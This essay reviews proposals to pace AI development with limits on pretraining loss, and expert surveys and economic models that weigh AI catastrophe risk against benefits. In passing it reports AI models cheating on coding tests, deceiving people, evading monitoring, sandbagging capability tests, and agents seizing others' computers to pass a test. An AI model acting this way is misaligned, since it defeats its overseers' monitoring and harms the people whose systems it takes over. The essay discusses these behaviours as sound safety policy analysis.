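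Pachocki also expects that models will recognise tests more often and that the main current ways of checking their alignment will work less well. He therefore proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They wouldn't cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

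The essay calls for an industry standard to specify the first limit and the milestone, but doesn't supply either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that several OpenAI staff quickly said the essay wasn't a specific proposal. In a comment on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If so, developers will have to choose between a very long stop and a milestone that gives only weak evidence of safety.

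On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that they suggest using Pachocki's measure for the limits.

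But perplexity is a strange scale for comparing AI with people, because people are worse at guessing the next token than even small language models from several years ago. By this measure, AI overtook people long before it could do most of their work. The proposal also doesn't specify how to quantify how far an AI exceeds human ability, or who would judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

### Seven times faster

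If the recent trend continues, companies have little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

| Rate of fall | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
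|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

The second rate is about seven times the first, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. If the first rate is right, the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about eight months at four times that rate and just over three months at ten times.

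A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, so no model can reduce the loss to zero, and progress should get harder as a model approaches the lowest possible value. Nobody knows what that value is, so it is unclear how much progress a given fall in loss represents. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would be more than a third of the possible improvement if the lowest value were 0.6, but about an eighth if it were 0.3.

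### Is the bend real?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

One possible cause is a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. GPT-4o uses a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, and if it produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict. For example, if a text went from 1,000 tokens to 950, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the early line on the graph may be too flat to show all the progress made before 2026. The change can't explain the steep fall since February, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

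Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code even if they hadn't improved much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, which is some evidence against Ord's objection, although OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

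A bigger puzzle is that two indices of finished models' capabilities, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching bend. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress came from later training and reasoning. METR hypothesizes that those gains slowed just as pretraining sped up, which could have kept overall capability rising steadily.

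Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR, and this is the best evidence that the change in OpenAI's loss is real. Anthropic's figures come from different data, so an error in OpenAI's test set couldn't affect them. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily beforehand. OpenAI's recent fall is therefore probably real, but the factor of seven also depends on how flat the earlier line was, which is more doubtful.

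### What a limit on loss would miss

Anthropic's curve became public on 4 December, when the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's main examples, which use Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

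| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. The 19 open models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If leading companies followed the same pattern, the limit would cut their rate of progress to about 52% of what it would otherwise be, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

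Ivanov considers this the largest slowdown a limit could achieve, since companies might evade the limit, and isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would also put more money and staff into other ways of improving their models, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. But those methods might give diminishing returns without better base models. No company has been under such a limit, so existing data can't show which effect would be larger.

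### Making a model look worse

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can manipulate loss through how they train and test a model. Companies usually have a reason to make test scores look better than they should, but this limit would give them a reason to make the scores look worse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to any token containing Z, its loss is infinite on text where such a token appears, however intelligent it is.

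A less obvious trick would be to move a tenth of every sensible token's probability to nonsense tokens. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would score about 0.81. The developer could then undo the change before using the model.

Outside evaluators with access to the model could probably catch such crude tricks, but they would have more trouble with a choice that had some legitimate purpose, such as training on less code. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety, because loss is at least a concrete number.

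### Pushing effort into a riskier stage

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. That stage may be more dangerous because a model can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations unlike their training.

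This concern is reasonable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test. But it supports limiting both stages more than it supports leaving pretraining alone, because a better base model can also make a misaligned agent more capable.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. If they stopped at a loss of 0.70 for a year while their methods kept improving at the recent pace, the first model after the limit lifted could go straight to about 0.54. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers couldn't try out their ideas on the largest models. Pachocki's plan for successive limits would help if the steps were small, because developers would have to stop and check their monitoring several times as the loss fell.

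Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or delay the use of new models, partly because of this build-up of better methods. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other ways of slowing down, but think that even a simple ban, lasting a few months, on training models with a lower loss would be good.

### One limit for several companies

A shared limit on pretraining loss would work only if companies measured loss the same way, but they use different private code for the measurement and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict and would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are.

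This part of the problem is easy to fix by dividing the total loss over a passage by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Two models that predict a passage equally well have the same total loss, say 700. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 reports 0.54. Both would report the same loss per character.

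Companies would still need to measure loss on the same text, and a published test would soon leak into training data. An outside evaluator could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's models on it, but companies would have to give the evaluator access to their base models. Until they do, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss is falling. That helps them judge whether development is speeding up, but not whether two companies have reached the same limit.

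### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan wants companies to track several measures of overall capability after all training is complete, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies, and to keep helping outside evaluators audit its work. Kaplan describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is still no reliable science of alignment.

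These measures are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but they have the problems that made loss attractive. Companies have to replace capability tests as models outgrow them, and a model can deliberately do badly on a test. That is probably less of a concern with a base model's loss, which testers calculate from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed text before any reinforcement learning.

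Companies could combine the two approaches by stopping when a model crosses either a loss limit or a capability limit. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145 on Anthropic's index would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. Developers couldn't avoid the rule just by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But they would have to agree on two numbers, and neither company has publicly proposed one so far.

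## How experts weigh the dangers against the benefits

Any limit on AI development would also delay whatever good the next models could do. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how large the lost benefits would be. Nobody can measure either yet, so researchers survey experts, while economists and philosophers try to work out how much risk the benefits would justify.

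### What 2,778 researchers said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. More than half gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. Yet 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. These answers are compatible because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

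Small changes in wording greatly changed researchers' estimates. Those asked about extinction from AI in general gave a median probability of 5%, but those asked only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI gave 10%. The second event is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. Respondents also gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to do every job only by 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks.

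About 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. Suppose worried researchers were twice as likely to reply (an invented figure). If 40% of respondents saw a risk of at least 10%, only 25% of all those invited would have seen a risk that high. The bias could also go the other way, since some of the most worried people may have left the field.

A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. On the general question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Three people who answered 1%, 5% and 42% would have the same median and almost the same mean. The mean is the better guide to expected harm, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot.

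When researchers asked the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard University a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about AI than most.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn them.

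### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI specialists among the experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but the gap barely narrowed.

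Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger if those estimates assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show that superforecasters misjudge how dangerous a given level of AI ability would be.

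The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, roughly every month. The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

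Even this panel has had trouble with wording. In its first round, members predicted what share of the panel would describe AI progress by the end of 2030 as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

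### One panel's view of both sides

In 2026, the panel forecast the dangers and benefits of AI in consecutive rounds. The risk figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the benefit figures from its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. "Slow" means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by then. A catastrophe here means AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

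| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries from about 2% a year recently to 5% by 2050. They expected life satisfaction to barely change, whether or not progress was rapid.

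Experts and superforecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They were most often thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

Without assuming a particular scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these estimates with Amodei's 25%, which was his estimate of the chance of things going "really, really badly". The paper describes his figure as a chance of human extinction, but things going that badly could include a permanent dictatorship that killed far fewer than 10% of people.

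Part of the remaining gap is about how fast AI will advance. In spring 2026, the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outdo skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If so, they expected it around 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The AI Futures Project now expects something similar in the next year or two. The panel also thought that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours.

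Someone who has since become certain of rapid progress might raise the panel's 2050 figure from 2% to about 5%. That is still far below 25%, so different expectations about speed can't explain the whole disagreement. The rest must come from different definitions or different views of how dangerous very capable AI would be.

### What divides the main positions

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the risk of an AI disaster. Yudkowsky puts it above 95%, Bengio at 20%, and Amodei between 10% and 25%, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, puts it below 0.01%. They don't all mean the same thing by disaster, so the claims behind their estimates are more useful than the numbers.

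Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods can't give a superintelligence goals that would let people survive. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building one eventually, after a very long delay.

Bengio thinks a safer design may be possible. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. For this to work, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to be wrong about how hard it is to control what a trained system learns. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, takes a more reserved position than he does. It gives no overall probability of catastrophe and describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

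Amodei expects agents with goals to be safe enough if companies build them carefully. He thinks the chance of disaster from developing AI depends on what developers and governments do, so he rejects the idea that it is fixed, as in a roll of the dice. He and Bengio differ mainly on whether companies can learn to control such agents while they compete to build them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about AI's dangers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Adoption takes time because a new ability has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work. In risky fields such as medicine, regulation and testing slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of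 AI systems by limiting what they may access, monitoring them and designing them to fail safely. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can develop powerful models, because such restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, disagree with Amodei over how quickly abilities shown in the laboratory turn into real-world power. In November 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team published an article on their common ground. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if systems soon matched people at everything.

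Slow adoption protects people from harms that arise when businesses and governments come to depend on AI. It protects them less from AI that speeds up research inside the company that built it, or from an attack by a model that nobody outside that company has used, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But several of the 2026 incidents happened because companies hadn't applied the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

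LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and won't lead to human-level intelligence. Their progress in mathematics and hacking during 2026 weakens this argument. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. The progress of language models doesn't refute this second argument, but the Hugging Face agents seized other people's computers just to pass a test, so AI may not need a desire to dominate to do harm.

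Of these people, Amodei changed his position most openly in 2026, when he came to favour a slowdown. The expert panel's views changed less, with its average rating of AI's expected importance by 2040 rising from 7.86 to 8.06 out of ten in the nine months to spring 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares had little reason to revise their views, since they had predicted that agents would misbehave as they have.

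### Benefits so far

People have already gained something from AI, though much less than its developers promise. One measure of the gain is how much money people would want in return for giving AI up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert predicted in summer 2026 that American chatbot users would ask for about $450 a month on average.

This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and a minority of heavy users probably raise the average a lot. In 2019 experiments, people wanted about $17,530 a year to give up search engines and $8,414 to give up email, but the methods differed, so these figures allow only a rough comparison with AI.

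Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed using generative AI. An earlier trial with 71 patients had encouraging results, but drugs often fail in Phase 3, when researchers test them on many more people. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

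Insilico had chosen the drug by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a limit on training larger general-purpose models wouldn't have prevented this benefit. A decision about such a limit should depend on how much the next models would add to what people can do with existing ones.

The expert panel suggests that advanced AI might do less for medicine than Amodei hopes, or do it more slowly. Many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main factor in reducing deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

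### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of extinction. That risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% of six times consumption), so it is worth taking. If the chance of extinction were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and people should switch the AI off at once.

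As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In Jones's example with a 1% risk, they should stop using advanced AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called gamma.

If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when *c* is about 55. If gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the last, and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57.

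| Gamma | Consumption when people should stop | Time running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 years | 2% |

With a gamma of 2, even infinite wealth has limited value. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 units of wellbeing at today's consumption and can never be worth more than 7.

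### Why longer lives change the answer

AI that made the economy grow this fast would probably improve medicine too. Jones therefore considers a second case, in which people face the whole risk of extinction once, when they start using the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

If gamma is 2, his formula gives a total welfare of 325 without AI and 350 with immediate infinite wealth, in arbitrary units. People should then accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/350, or 7%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years, welfare rises to 467 and the acceptable risk to 30%. Longer lives make such a difference because each extra year adds just as much welfare as the last, while extra wealth adds less and less.

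The panel's longevity forecasts are far more modest than Jones's. If life expectancy is 95 instead of 85 and growth is 5% instead of 2%, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 23% for a gamma of 1, 9% for a gamma of 2, and 7% for a gamma of 3.

According to the panel's median estimates, rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, the gamble would be close to break-even for a gamma of 2 or 3. If most of them killed closer to 10% of people, it would be well worth taking. This calculation is very rough because it treats the benefits and the danger as immediate, while the panel expects both to arrive over decades. It also combines medians from separate questions, which may not reflect any one expert's opinion.

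### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread concern about superintelligence, now argues that long delays in developing it would usually be bad for people alive today. He thinks comparing its development to Russian roulette is misleading, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers to compare it to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery.

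Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would end ageing and give survivors another 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only ten years to the original 40, the limit would be 20%.

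The choice changes if people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay, in years, is:

*delay = ln[p(m + r) ÷ (m − n)] ÷ r*

Here *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m* (1 in 40) before a successful launch and *n* (1 in 1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative answer, people should launch immediately.

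| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle of the table, a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, so waiting one year reduces it by about two percentage points. During that year, about 2.5% of people die of other causes, though a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so a short wait is enough. When safety work achieves very little, waiting only increases the number of deaths.

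In more detailed versions of his analysis, Bostrom accounts for people valuing distant years less and assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Such a pause is safe only if the system can't do serious harm while researchers study it, but the Hugging Face attack began during a company's own tests. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move development into secret or military projects.

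The best launch date varies from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent might be reasonable for humanity as a whole, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. If those people run the leading companies, they may launch too early for everyone else.

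### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and counting them can reverse the calculation's conclusion.

Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. At the current death rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. The lower risk would save, on average, only 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. But if 100 billion more people would be born if humanity survives (an invented and fairly modest number), the same reduction would save a further billion lives on average.

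Whether those future lives should count is a moral question that surveys and tests can't settle. One view is that nobody is harmed by never being born. Another is that the end of humanity would be much worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because it would also end everything their descendants might have done. Bostrom used to emphasise the second view, and says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't present his overall opinion. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration regardless. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

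In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% when gamma, the measure of risk aversion, is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because a planner who hardly discounts the future puts far more value on longer lives, which every later generation would enjoy too.

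The figure of 91% depends on a constant birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year, and doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%. In both cases, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which could lower the acceptable risk.

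### Paying to reduce the risk

People who disagree about how much future generations matter can still agree that the world should spend more on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives no weight to future people in his main calculation. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual economic output per person.

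How much to spend on reducing AI risk depends on what the money can achieve. In his central case, Jones assumes that half of a 1% risk is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. Under those assumptions, it is best to spend about 16% of output each year for a decade. Spending at least 1% of output was justified in most of the cases he tried.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a 0.3% risk of death. But people knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows how much a billion dollars of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI. In Jones's model, the optimal spending is zero if the risk is small and the money does little to reduce it.
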